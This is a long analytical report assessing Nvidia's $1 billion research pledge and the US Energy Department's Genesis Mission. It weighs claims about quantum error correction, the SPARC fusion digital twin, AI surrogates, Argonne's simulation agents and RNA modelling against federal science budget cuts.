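The best-known result for Nvidia's quantum software comes from Fermilab, the Energy Department's particle physics laboratory near Chicago. It concerns CUDA-Q Logical, which Nvidia added to CUDA-Q in September 2026 for designing applications for fault-tolerant machines. Designers have to choose an algorithm, an error-correcting code and hardware together, because changing one changes what the other two require. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s new quantum layer cut Fermilab’s design work*, reports that a Fermilab team explored combinations of these in three weeks. Anna Grassellino, the laboratory's chief technology officer, said the same work would normally have taken about five months.

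That is a saving of almost 19 weeks, or a speedup of about seven times. The baseline is the laboratory's estimate of its usual pace, since nobody reported a second team doing the same work without the software. The gain is still believable, because recalculating everything after each change is repetitive work that software does well. But the team saved time exploring designs for a computer that doesn't exist yet, and only building one can show whether the designs are good.

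The same caution applies to an estimate by two quantum companies, Iceberg Quantum and Diraq, that 150,000 physical qubits could provide 1,000 logical ones. That is 150 per logical qubit, compared with 241 in the example above and 1,057 for the more reliable version. Nvidia says this is roughly ten times fewer than earlier estimates, but Stanciuc notes that the company doesn't say whose estimates it means, and that the figure comes from simulation.

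Nvidia released CUDA-Q Logical as open-source software the month before it announced the pledge. Fermilab therefore didn't need the $1 billion to get this result, and other laboratories don't need it to attempt the same.

### The Quantum Genesis competition

Quantum Genesis, the quantum computing part of the Genesis Mission, aims to deploy the first fault-tolerant, scientifically relevant quantum computer by 2028, according to *Energy Department Announces Initiative*, a notice on the government's quantum website. Quantum Computing Report traces the programme to two executive orders and says that in May the Energy Department asked which companies could deliver such a machine in time.

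The $215 million competition is the programme's main offer to companies. That sum is a maximum, which the department plans to pay to American firms as they reach technical milestones (Graham, 2026, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*). The target is a system with at least 100 logical qubits by 2028 (Ivezic, 2026, *DOE $215M Q Competition*).

With the surface code, 100 logical qubits would take 24,100 physical qubits in the d = 11 example. At the error rates Google reported in 2024, they would take about 146,000 if each logical qubit had to reach one error in a million. Today's machines have at most thousands of physical qubits. A winner will need many more qubits, much better ones, or a code that uses them more efficiently. Some newer codes store several logical qubits in one block. CUDA-Q Logical can use codes of this type from Infleqtion, but Ivezic (2026) points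 out in *Infleqtion qLDPC NVIDIA CUDA-Q Logical* that the code in question has not yet run on hardware.

On October 8 the Department of Energy also named eight Quantum Genesis Priority Applications, scientific problems that will guide the development of the quantum computers and help the department evaluate them. The National Science and Technology Challenges play a similar role in the programme's AI work. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications* that the list came with no public benchmarks. Until the department publishes some, a company can't know how accurate its machine's answers have to be, or which ordinary computer the machine has to outperform.

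The military is also funding quantum computing. Evertiq's *Department of War announces $350M in quantum computing initiatives* (2026) describes the effort as complementing the Energy Department's competition and applications.

### The Harvard-led award

Nvidia's clearest role in federally funded quantum research is in a Phase II project led by the physicist Mikhail Lukin at Harvard. The Energy Department is giving the team $12 million. *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (Sweet, 2026) lists the team's other members as MIT, Cornell, three national laboratories, Nvidia, Anthropic and QuEra, a company co-founded by Lukin that builds quantum computers from neutral atoms.

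The project is based on the idea that some errors matter more than others. An error that would ruin a chemistry calculation might hardly affect a simulation of a magnet. The team will train AI models to identify which errors matter for problems in materials science, chemistry, nuclear science and quantum simulation. It will then use AI to design codes and decoders for each kind of problem, and test them on hardware at Harvard, MIT and QuEra.

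Those tests make the project more informative than a design study. Lukin and his collaborators also have a good starting point, because their work published in 2025 got errors low enough that adding qubits reduced the logical error rate. The risk is that a specialised code works for one calculation but needs a lot of redesign for the next.

The $12 million is public money, and Nvidia's contribution to the project has no published value.

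### What the pledge could add

If a third of Nvidia's $1 billion went to quantum computing, the field would receive about $67 million a year. One year of that in cash would pay for five projects the size of Harvard's, but the same amount given as computing would be harder to use well. A machine with 1,000 physical qubits has room for four logical qubits with d = 11, which produce less than half a gigabit of measurements a second. A few GPUs could probably decode that, so a large donation of decoding hardware would be of little use until there are larger quantum computers. Researchers could use more GPUs now for simulation, training decoders and searches like the one for better circuits.

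The people who build qubits mostly need equipment and staff rather than computing. Their work lowers the physical error rate, p, and at code distance d = 11, halving p cuts logical errors by a factor of 64. No decoder Nvidia has described improves accuracy by nearly that much. A pledge of GPU time and models would therefore help with real but secondary problems.

Nvidia could fund the builders by buying shares in them. Reports of the pledge, including Constantin's, do not mention shares, so it is unknown whether the $1 billion includes any. In September 2025 Nvidia's venture capital arm, NVentures, joined funding rounds for the quantum computing companies Quantinuum, PsiQuantum and QuEra. Quantinuum and PsiQuantum raised $1.6 billion between them from all investors. Taking part in a few more rounds of that size could use up a large part of the pledge. It would also make Nvidia a part-owner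 of firms that may compete for the $215 million.

New partnerships might also count towards the total. On November 16, at a supercomputing conference in Chicago, Nvidia, IBM and Fermilab announced a platform for designing quantum and ordinary computers together. Nvidia's DGX B200 systems will connect to IBM's quantum computers, including ones with its Nighthawk processor. *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes* (Rojas, 2026) gives real-time error correction as the goal. IBM (2026) describes these as plans, so there are no results to judge yet.

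The competition's target date is 2028, so help that Nvidia provides in the last years of its pledge will come too late for it.

### Results that would count as progress

Nvidia's reported results are mostly about speed, and many come from simulations. Stronger evidence would come from running machines.

| Area | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The decoder is faster on simulated errors | It keeps up with a running machine for hours and lowers the logical error rate |
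| Calibration | Staff spend less time on it | p falls across the whole device and stays low |
| Design | A team explores more options in less time | A team builds the design and its error rate matches the prediction |
| Complete machine | A company announces 100 logical qubits | The machine solves a priority application more accurately or cheaply than the best ordinary computer |

A count of logical qubits means little without their error rate. A hundred logical qubits that make one error in 1,000 operations would be no more useful for a long calculation than a hundred good physical qubits. A company should also publish how quickly errors fall as d increases, because that shows whether a larger machine would work. Sandia National Laboratories has built a benchmark called QUOPS to measure progress across different kinds of quantum computer, and it should make companies' claims easier to compare.

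Readers can credit the pledge with any of these results only if they also know what the team received from Nvidia after October 2026 and what it would have done without it. A laboratory has received something new if it lowers its error rate with an Nvidia engineer's help or a refrigerator that Nvidia paid for, but not if it only downloads CUDA-Q, which was already available.

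## Judging the work in fusion, materials and medicine

Nvidia's products are more central to research in fusion, materials and biology than to quantum computing, because researchers in those three fields already depend on large calculations. AI can speed up their work in three main ways.

A surrogate is an AI model that imitates a slow simulation. Researchers run the simulation thousands of times and train the model to predict the result directly from the inputs. Berkeley Lab gives an example from fusion, where simulating how radio waves heat the fuel can take minutes but a control system has to respond in milliseconds. A surrogate can be fast enough, but it reproduces any mistakes in the simulation and is unreliable in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

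Generative models produce candidates, such as molecules or alloys that might have a useful property. One of the October Phase II projects, led by the University of Washington, is building tools to design enzymes. A model can generate thousands of enzyme designs in an afternoon, but biologists still have to make and test them, and many will not work. Ranking the candidates more accurately is therefore often more useful than generating more of them.

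Agents can set up and start a calculation, read the result and choose the next calculation, or give instructions to a robotic laboratory. Their pace depends on the slowest instrument they use, and an early mistake can spoil every step after it.

Fusion, materials and medical research all need good data. The Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group that supports fusion, warns that the Genesis Mission's platform will be only as effective as the data it receives.

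### A faster step and a faster project

Companies usually report how much faster one step has become. The remaining steps limit the effect on the whole project, just as the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits the gain from a GPU. If a step takes a share *f* of a project and becomes *s* times as fast, the project takes

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

of its former time. For a step that takes 20% of the project and becomes 100 times as fast, that is 0.8 + 0.002, or about 80%. A project that used to take five months would take four. If the step became only 10 times as fast, the project would take 82% of its former time, and if it became a million times as fast, still 80%.

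The same formula shows how demanding the Genesis Mission's goal of doubling productivity is. To halve a project's length by making some steps 10 times as fast, researchers would have to speed up steps that take up about 56% of its original length.

But researchers often use a faster step to do more work instead of finishing early. A team that once had time for 20 simulations might run 2,000 and find a better design. The project would take as long as before, so reviewers would need to compare the new design with the one the old method would have produced.

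### The SPARC digital twin

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building SPARC, a type of fusion machine called a tokamak, in Devens, Massachusetts. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Hydrogen nuclei in the plasma fuse and release energy. Q is the ratio of the fusion power to the power that heats the plasma. CFS designed SPARC to exceed a Q of 10, but its first big target is a Q above 1, which it calls net fusion energy. A power station needs a Q far above 1, because Q leaves out the electricity for magnets and cooling.

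CFS is developing the twin with Nvidia and the German industrial company Siemens, Nuclear News reported in January (*CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin*, 2026). In October the Department of Energy chose the project for a Phase II award. Four national laboratories are taking part, and the one at Princeton will supply data, simulation codes and computing power, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Nvidia invested in CFS in 2025, so it also has a financial interest in the result.

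Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion* explains how the company (CFS) builds a digital twin of its SPARC fusion machine. CFS imports the designs of SPARC's more than two million parts from Siemens' software into a three-dimensional model built with Nvidia's Omniverse software, then adds simulations of the plasma, including AI surrogates. Google DeepMind is working with CFS on how to operate the machine. Fortune (2026) reports that CFS compares DeepMind's AI to a co-pilot and the digital twin to a virtual aeroplane.

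The twin is already somewhat useful during construction. According to *Digital twin workflow development for SPARC* (Looby, 2025), CFS measures the parts as it installs them and calculates how small misalignments will affect the plasma. Once SPARC is running, staff will be able to test planned experiments on the twin, compare its predictions with the results, and track wear.

The company's claims about speed are harder to assess. It says that AI surrogates make weeks-long simulations run "millions of times faster", and also that AI can help simulations run in milliseconds instead of months. A millionfold speed-up would cut a two-week simulation to about a second, but cutting one month to one millisecond would take a speed-up of about 2.6 billion times. Latitude Media reported that CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, expects the twin to compress years of manual experimentation into weeks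 of virtual optimisation. It could do that only for experiments that a simulation can replace.

### A surrogate with published numbers

Researchers from MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and CFS, which funded the work, have published much more precise figures for one surrogate. SPARC's magnets stretch the plasma vertically, which improves its performance but can make it drift up or down until it hits the wall. The growth rate is how fast the drift builds up. At 100 per second, for example, the drift grows 2.7-fold every 10 milliseconds. A detailed simulation takes about three minutes to calculate the rate, far too long for a control system.

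*Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,162 plasma states from Alcator C-Mod, an older tokamak at MIT, and 8,734 simulated ones for SPARC. The team kept 15% for testing. They also compared the surrogate on 847 cases with an older method that is fast because it treats the plasma as a rigid object.

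| Method | Time on one processor core | Average difference from the detailed simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation | About 3 minutes | None, by definition |
| Rigid-plasma method | 1.2 milliseconds | 31.7 per second |
| AI surrogate | 35 milliseconds | 5.4 per second |

The surrogate's error is only about a sixth as large as that of the rigid-plasma method, which a control system could use. The surrogate is about 29 times slower than that method, but it takes just over a millisecond on a GPU, which is still practical. The gain in accuracy matters more than the surrogate's 5,100-fold speedup over the detailed simulation, because a control system could never have used that simulation.

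The surrogate did worse on a machine that was not in its training data. When trained only on C-Mod, it had an average error of 18.7 per second on a set of SPARC cases, compared with 8.1 when the training data included SPARC. Even the version trained on both machines missed 5.8% of the SPARC cases in which the growth rate was above 100 per second. Its estimated uncertainty was usually high for the cases it missed, but was low for 11% of them. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the surrogate can't be the only safety barrier.

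All these figures compare the surrogate with a simulation, because SPARC has not yet run. If the simulation is wrong about SPARC, the surrogate will be wrong too.

The surrogate also needed little computing. Producing the 18,896 examples at three minutes each would take about 945 hours on one processor core, and training took 32 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU. At $3 an hour, the GPU time would cost less than $100. Physicists' time and good data must have cost far more, so free computing would have made little difference to this project. Free computing would matter more for surrogates of simulations that take weeks, because producing thousands of examples is then expensive.

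*Shadow masks predictions in SPARC tokamak plasma-facing components using HEAT code* (Corona, Scotto d'Abusco and colleagues, 2025) presents a surrogate model that predicts which surfaces in SPARC's exhaust region lie in "magnetic shadow", where neighbouring parts protect them from the plasma's heat. The group hopes to use it for real-time control. The Department of Energy and CFS funded the work well before Nvidia made its pledge.

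### Energy gain by 2028

Nvidia's Ian Buck said SPARC is meant to show energy gain by 2028. Darío Gil of the Energy Department hopes the twin will help SPARC reach energy gain within weeks or months of starting, according to EconoTimes. CFS said in August 2026 that it would start operating SPARC in the coming months.

Success would be weak evidence of the twin's quality, though. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the CFS blog, quotes the company's head of plasma physics, Phil Snyder, as saying that Q above 1 is "not an extremely difficult milestone" for a machine designed to exceed 10. If Snyder is right, SPARC could reach it through strong magnets and a cautious design, with or without a twin. A broken magnet could also make SPARC miss the date, however good the twin was.

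Gil pointed out that the only earlier energy gain, at Lawrence Livermore, came nearly 20 years after that effort began. But Livermore's machine uses lasers instead of magnets, so the comparison doesn't show how much time a twin can save. CFS could provide better evidence by recording the twin's prediction before each experiment and publishing it with the measurement. It could also report how many attempts the team needed to reach each new level of performance and compare that with similar campaigns on older tokamaks.

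### Argonne's simulation agents

Another of Buck's examples was a joint project with Argonne National Laboratory. He said it lets researchers simulate materials, gather the data and write their reports in days, where this used to take weeks. He may have meant a system of AI agents that the lab developed to simulate materials atom by atom, but the accounts don't confirm this.

In such a simulation, the computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves each one slightly and repeats this millions of times. The researcher must first build the initial arrangement of atoms, choose a formula for the forces between them, and write the input files. Afterwards, they must extract a useful property, such as the melting point, from a huge file of atomic positions. Each stage can require different software. Argonne says its agents help novices use tools that normally require an expert, and make the work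 faster and easier to repeat. The team developed them on Carbon, a computing cluster at the laboratory's Center for Nanoscale Materials.

The time saved depends on how experienced a researcher Buck had in mind. A beginner might spend most of three weeks learning the software, and an agent could skip most of that learning. An expert with ready-made scripts might save only a day or two. The agents don't make the simulation itself run faster unless they choose a more efficient one.

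Suppose a team does four such studies during a year-long project, and each takes three working days instead of 15. The team saves 48 of about 250 working days, or 19%. That is valuable, but much less than the fivefold speed-up of each study. *Argonne’s AI agents push materials R&D toward days-long cycles*, on the marketing website MarketScale, reports the laboratory's bolder claim that agents could cut materials discovery from months or years to days. That could apply to finding candidates on a computer, but making a new alloy and testing whether it cracks after a year of use takes as long as before.

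Accuracy may be a bigger concern than speed. A formula that accurately describes the forces in a solid metal can fail when the metal melts, and an agent that chooses the wrong formula could still report a believable number. Argonne could test the agents on materials with known properties, such as aluminium, which melts at 660 °C. A harder test would be to have them predict the properties of a new material before another group measures them.

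### RNA structures and the road to a medicine

Huang put medicine first among the fields where he expects discoveries. One of the October biology awards concerns RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions and helps control what cells do. Like a protein, an RNA molecule folds into a shape that affects its function.

Researchers trained AI models to predict protein shapes using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 200,000 measured structures. Only about 1% of those structures are of RNA alone. A team led by the University of California San Diego therefore plans to expand the RNA structure database fivefold and train models on it. The Department of Energy's description of the project names only the lead university, so the evidence that Nvidia takes part is Buck's statement that the company is involved in every Phase II project.

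The team's baseline will be the results of CASP16, a 2024 contest in which researchers predicted structures that others had measured but not yet published. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch et al., 2025) reports that no prediction of a previously unseen natural RNA structure scored above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Groups of human experts also did better than the automatic systems. A model trained on the larger database should do better in a similar blind test, especially on RNA unlike anything in its training data. The fivefold increase in structures will help less if most of the new ones resemble those already in the database.

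The project is also further from medicine than Huang's statement might suggest. The department says the project will help scientists engineer resilient crops and sustainable microbes. New crops still have to grow in fields for several seasons, and if the same models led to a drug, it would have to go through clinical trials. If a drug needs four years in the laboratory and eight in trials and review, halving the laboratory time would shorten the total from 12 years to 10.

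Better predictions could help more by preventing failures. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. If better choices raised the success rate from 10% to 15%, companies would test fewer than seven drugs for each success instead of ten. But showing that AI had caused such an improvement would take many years of trials.

### What "involved" means

Buck's count of Nvidia's projects includes more than 170 in Phase I and all 14 in Phase II, but one of the Phase II awards is hard to trace. The department announced 12 Phase II awards in October, and Penn State describes Prometheus, the reactor project from July, as the first, which makes 13. If the department made one more Phase II award between the two announcements, that would explain both Nvidia's count of 14 and the department's total of 297 projects, which is one more than its lists contain.

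Nvidia's role in SPARC is well documented, but its role in some other Phase II projects is less clear. MOAT-Core, led by Berkeley Lab, is to build a shared AI platform for designing and running particle accelerators. The lab mentions an earlier stage of the project and a partnership with Nvidia on NVQLink, but as separate examples. AXESS, led by Fermilab, will use AI to design microchips that can survive radiation, extreme cold or the conditions in space. Nvidia has obvious expertise in chip design, but the department doesn't explain in its description what the company will contribute. Physical tests will limit the pace of both projects, because operators need time on an accelerator to check new settings and a chip factory usually takes months to make a new design.

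The value of Nvidia's involvement to the researchers depends on the form it takes.

| What Nvidia might contribute | What it would add |
|---|---|
| GPUs or free software that the team already uses | Nothing new |
| Credits or paid software | Whatever the team uses and could not otherwise afford |
| Occasional advice | Help with particular problems, and perhaps faster code |
| An engineer for the whole project | A new team member with rare skills |
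| Joint research | New methods that Nvidia and the team develop and publish together |

Nvidia could assign one full-time engineer to each of the 184 projects with about 1% of its American staff. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier, an engineer would cost $375,000 over the nine months of a Phase I project, at least half as much as the grant. The teams would probably mention help on that scale. More likely, Nvidia is doing a lot in a few projects, such as SPARC, and much less in most of the others. The department could settle this by publishing each team's partners and what each partner has agreed to provide.

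### Whether AI tools raise scientific output

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) examined three large collections of preprints, which are papers posted before journals review them. Scientists who appeared to use language models posted about a third more papers in the collection covering physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more in those for biology and the social sciences. But polished writing became a less reliable sign of good research, and some of the extra papers may reflect faster writing more than faster discovery.

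*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of this difference probably arose because ambitious, well-funded scientists were quicker to adopt AI. The study also found that AI use narrowed the range of topics scientists studied by 4.6%, perhaps because it drew them to problems with plenty of data.

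In materials science, MIT has disowned a former student's preprint that seemed to offer much stronger evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* reported that researchers at a large company discovered 44% more materials after they received an AI tool. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the 44% figure is not reliable evidence of what AI can do in a laboratory.

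People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. METR reported in February 2026 that newer tools probably do speed programmers up. The programmers' mistake is still a reason to be careful with estimates like "weeks to days", unless somebody timed the work with and without AI.

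Duraisamy (2026), in *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*, reports a concern among participants that the Genesis Mission could meet its goal and double output while destroying the conditions that produce the 1% of work that matters. This is an opinion, but it fits the narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured.

The Energy Department is unusually well placed to estimate what the awards add. It turned down more than 4,700 applications for the first awards, and some of those teams must have only just missed. It could follow those teams and the ones that only just won for several years, then compare their confirmed results. To isolate the effect of Nvidia's help, the department would also have to know which teams received it. Ideally, it would offer that help by lottery where more teams wanted it than Nvidia could support.

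## Whether company pledges add to public research money

A gift to science adds to public money only if the government still spends what it would have spent without it. If a university receives $1 million of computing from Nvidia and loses a $1 million federal grant, it has the same income on paper but can no longer pay the people who worked on the grant.

By April 2026, six months before Nvidia's pledge, the administration had already asked Congress for deep cuts to science in 2027. It had asked for a similar cut to the Energy Department's science office the year before. The pledge therefore did not cause these requests, but it could make later cuts easier to defend. Some of the public money in the Genesis Mission may also have come out of other research.

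### The administration's case

The administration argues that the country can get more from what it already owns. The White House said in July that the national laboratories and other agencies already have the data and computing power needed for science with AI. The $5 billion in federal commitments is meant to connect them. One shared platform should cost less than separate platforms for 15 agencies, and a company that donates chips or models to it can reach scientists at all of them.

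The other part of the case is the goal of doubling research productivity within ten years, which Darío Gil repeated in June, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). If researchers achieve more with each dollar, they could do as much science with a smaller budget.

Some rough arithmetic shows how far that argument can go. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. The administration asked for 15% less for the Energy Department's Office of Science in 2027, so productivity would have to rise by 18% to keep output the same, which would take a little over two years at that pace. For the National Science Foundation (NSF) it asked for 55% less. Productivity would then have to rise 2.2-fold, and even the promised doubling would leave the country with less research than before. (This assumes that output is proportional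 to spending, which is crude.)

Gil told Axios that Congress has to appropriate more for research and pass a bipartisan law to make the Genesis Mission last (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). He hasn't argued that AI makes research budgets less necessary. In November he said "we are limited by funding" and gave this as a reason why partnerships matter (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). On this account, the companies' support partly makes up for a shortage of public money, rather than adding to a budget that is already sufficient.

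### The budgets beside the pledge

The 2027 fiscal year began on October 1, 2026, but Congress has not yet agreed on a budget for it. A stopgap law funds the Energy Department at 2026 levels until December 11.

| Budget | 2026 appropriation | 2027 request | Proposals in Congress for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's Office of Science | $8.4 billion | $7.1 billion | House committee: $8.5 billion |
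| National Science Foundation | About $8.8 billion | $4.0 billion | House committee: $7 billion; Senate committee: $8.8 billion |
| National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences | $914 million | $594 million | House committee: $914 million |

The first and third rows come from Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026), written for the American Geophysical Union. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives the Office of Science's 2026 figure as $8.25 billion because it leaves out a supplement from the 2021 infrastructure law. The NSF figures come from Liu's *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (2026), Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

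The environmental health institute is one of the 27 institutes and centres of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which together have a budget of more than $45 billion. The administration also wanted to move the institute out of NIH, but the House committee refused.

Nvidia's $200 million a year equals 2.4% of the Office of Science's budget, 2.3% of NSF's and less than 0.5% of NIH's. The administration requested cuts to the Office of Science and NSF totaling about $6.1 billion a year, roughly 30 times Nvidia's annual amount. Even if all eleven companies delivered their entire $2.4 billion in credits and tools in a single year, it would equal only about 40% of the cuts requested for that year.

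Congress seems unlikely to go that far. The House committee would slightly raise the Office of Science's budget but cut NSF's by 20%. The Senate committee would give NSF a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). If something close to the Senate's figures becomes law, Nvidia's help would come while federal science budgets are fairly steady. If the House's NSF cut becomes law, the foundation would lose about $1.8 billion a year, nine times the pledge's stated annual value.

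The administration also wants to change who gets the money. Michael Kratsios's July report recommended steering federal research funding towards individual scientists and AI-ready systems rather than universities, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Universities are the first group Nvidia named, so some could gain access to GPUs while losing grants.

### What is in the $5 billion

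The White House did not publish a breakdown of the $5 billion in federal commitments. About $2.1 billion of it can be traced to NSF and the Department of War (see the earlier section). The total presumably also includes the Energy Department's spending on the programme, about $600 million.

| Part of the total | Amount | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's automated laboratories, data systems and datasets | About $560 million | Probably NSF's regular budget, which stayed at about $8.8 billion from 2025 to 2026 |
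| Department of War, 2026 | Over $200 million | A budget year already under way |
| Department of War, 2027 | Over $1.3 billion | Plans for a budget year that had not begun |
| Energy Department's platform and first call for projects | About $613 million | Mostly regular appropriations and laboratories' own research funds |

The last row relies on *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that broadly supports the programme. According to the analysis, most of the money came from the department's annual appropriations, including money for work that the Office of Science was already funding, or from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, the part of each laboratory's budget that its managers can spend on their own scientists' ideas. Some also came from the 2025 tax and spending law, which gave the department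 $150 million for civilian AI research and its nuclear weapons agency $115 million.

Only that $265 million, about 5% of the $5 billion, can be clearly identified as a new appropriation for this purpose. Even if the department spent all of it on the platform and the first projects, about $350 million of their cost must have come from budgets it would have had anyway. The share of new money could be higher, because nearly half of the $5 billion remains untraced, but the White House has given no reason to think it is.

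Much of the work also predates the programme. IFP notes that the department drew most of its 26 challenges from existing projects at the national laboratories. Idaho National Laboratory was already building digital twins of reactors, for example, and a laboratory in Colorado was already simulating the electricity grid. The programme could still help these older projects if it brings them better data, more computing or an industrial partner. But adding the $5 billion to the companies' $2.4 billion would overstate the new support for science, because the total includes a good deal of research that the public was already paying for.

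The administration also asked to transfer $1.2 billion from hydrogen projects to its AI and quantum office, but both chambers rejected the request. In November the Senate committee instead proposed capping work related to the Genesis Mission in three Energy Department offices at about $467.8 million, Wilkinson reports. Nvidia's stated $200 million a year would equal more than two-fifths of that, so the company could gain considerable influence over what the programme's scientists can do.

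### What computing can't pay for

Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, told Liu that the department's first $293 million for projects was "a good thing to do". But he was worried that the administration wanted to cut NSF by 55% at the same time. The two agencies do different jobs, and NSF paid for decades of basic research that made today's AI possible. An NSF representative replied that the agencies' programmes are complementary and that they coordinate their plans.

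If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, including tuition and overheads, $200 million in cash grants would support 2,000 students for a year. The same amount in compute credits would not pay for any students, though it could help those who already have funding work faster.

Eric Yu, an AI researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Liu that a shortage of grants had led the university's computer science department, which might use Nvidia's chips, to limit recruitment to three graduate research scholars. Many professors had recruited nobody the previous year. This is one person's account of one department. The limit also dates from 2024, before the present administration took office, so the cuts since then can't be the whole explanation.

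The same problem applies to instruments. The Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility has sites with radars, lasers and other instruments that record clouds and sunlight, and researchers use the measurements to check and improve climate models. Zhang reported in April that the department's 2027 request would close the facility and cut related modelling work by 76%, with the remaining work concentrating on AI and the Genesis Mission. Scientists could train a model on the existing records, but they would have no new measurements from the facility to check it against, and more GPUs would not provide them. The House committee rejected most of the cut to this division, offering $800 million instead of the requested $396 million.

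The department also wants to shift money within computing. It requested only 1% less for its advanced scientific computing division, but Zhang found that the request would increase spending on supercomputers, quantum science and AI while cutting research in mathematics and computer science. Researchers in those two fields write the methods that let a simulation run well on a new chip. Oak Ridge found with Titan that most of the work of moving code to GPUs is restructuring it, so donated hardware is less useful when fewer people can do this.

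Scientific organisations have mostly asked for both kinds of support. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents researchers in universities, industry and national laboratories, asked the administration on September 21 for at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in 2028. Its first recommendation was more money for research in the physical sciences and other core fields. But the largest part of its proposed $1.6 billion increase, $600 million, would go to national missions that include the Genesis Mission, compared with $400 million for foundational research. IFP also wants Congress to fund the programme, provided the department sets clear goals and keeps paying for small, early ideas. It points out that some fields still lack the data or instruments that AI needs.

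Companies can offer engineering help as well as computing time. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that Microsoft pledged $60 million to the programme in July: $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, and $20 million in engineering and other help with using them. Nvidia may be planning something similar, since the December account of its pledge mentions staff and expertise. An engineer who adapts a program for GPUs can save a research group months, but the group still has to employ someone who knows which calculation is worth doing.

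### The dispute over diverted research money

The Energy Department's science office has been accused of taking money from other scientists to pay for the Genesis Mission. Gil "pushed back" on reports of this in an interview published on November 20, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

The most specific version of the accusation concerns nuclear physics. In April, Almeida (2026) reported on the blog of the software company Granted AI that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories had learned in March that their 2026 programme budgets would fall by about a third. These budgets pay for students, postdoctoral researchers and experiments. Almeida wrote that the department had moved the money to the Genesis Mission.

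The published budget shows that Congress did not make the cut. Congress gave nuclear physics $866 million in 2026, up from $826 million, according to the Department of Energy. Most of the increase went to building the Electron-Ion Collider, a new particle accelerator in New York. The part that covers research and running existing machines fell only slightly, from $716 million to $711 million. If research groups lost a third of their money, the department must have decided to spend it on something else.

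That doesn't prove the Genesis Mission received it. A third of the whole $711 million would be $237 million, most of what the department committed to the platform in December. Almeida probably means a third of a smaller sum for research groups. Running accelerators may also have become more expensive. The blog is not a strong source for the details, since it gives the administration's proposed 2026 cut to the Office of Science as 7%, while Zhang gives 14%.

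Some displacement is hard to avoid, though, because the Office of Science received almost the same amount in 2025 and 2026, apart from special supplements. If it started several hundred million dollars' worth of new work within that amount, other work had to end or shrink. Only projects that it continued under the new name would have displaced nothing. The earlier estimate of $350 million from existing budgets is therefore roughly the most that the platform and the first call for projects could have displaced, unless the awards cost more than the department planned in March. That is about 4% of the office's annual budget, and the department is spending some of it over three years. A loss of that size would be barely noticeable if spread evenly across fields, but it could be severe for a field that bore much of it.

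People can also mean different things by "diverting". Suppose the nuclear physics programme stops funding a group that measures rare decays and starts funding one that uses AI to analyse collisions. Officials can reasonably call this a new priority within the field, since the programme's total stays the same, but the group that lost its funding can also reasonably say that the Genesis Mission took its money.

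The law leaves the department some room to do this. An appropriations act sets the totals for large accounts, and an accompanying statement explains how Congress wants the agency to divide them. Agencies had always followed these statements, according to *One Year into the Trump Administration*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists. But in 2025 the Energy Department departed from them and moved more than $1 billion away from core clean energy programmes. Those programmes are outside the Office of Science, so the move is evidence that the department is willing to disregard the statements, but not that it did so for nuclear physics.

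The House committee expressed support for the Genesis Mission but asked for more detail on its costs, Villafranca reports. The Senate committee's ceiling would limit how much money the department could move into the programme. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that without stronger protections the administration could still delay or redirect research money. The department could settle most of the dispute by publishing what each science programme spent on grants in 2025 and 2026, with Genesis Mission projects listed separately.

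None of this money went to Nvidia's pledge, which came later. But if the department did take funds from nuclear physicists, credits from companies would be poor compensation, because most would go to teams that already work with AI.

### How short of computing researchers are

The case for the pledge is strongest if a lack of computing is holding scientists back. The best evidence for this is that scientists competing for time on the national laboratories' supercomputers together ask for several times the hours available. Liu reports that Gil has also spoken often of a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity.

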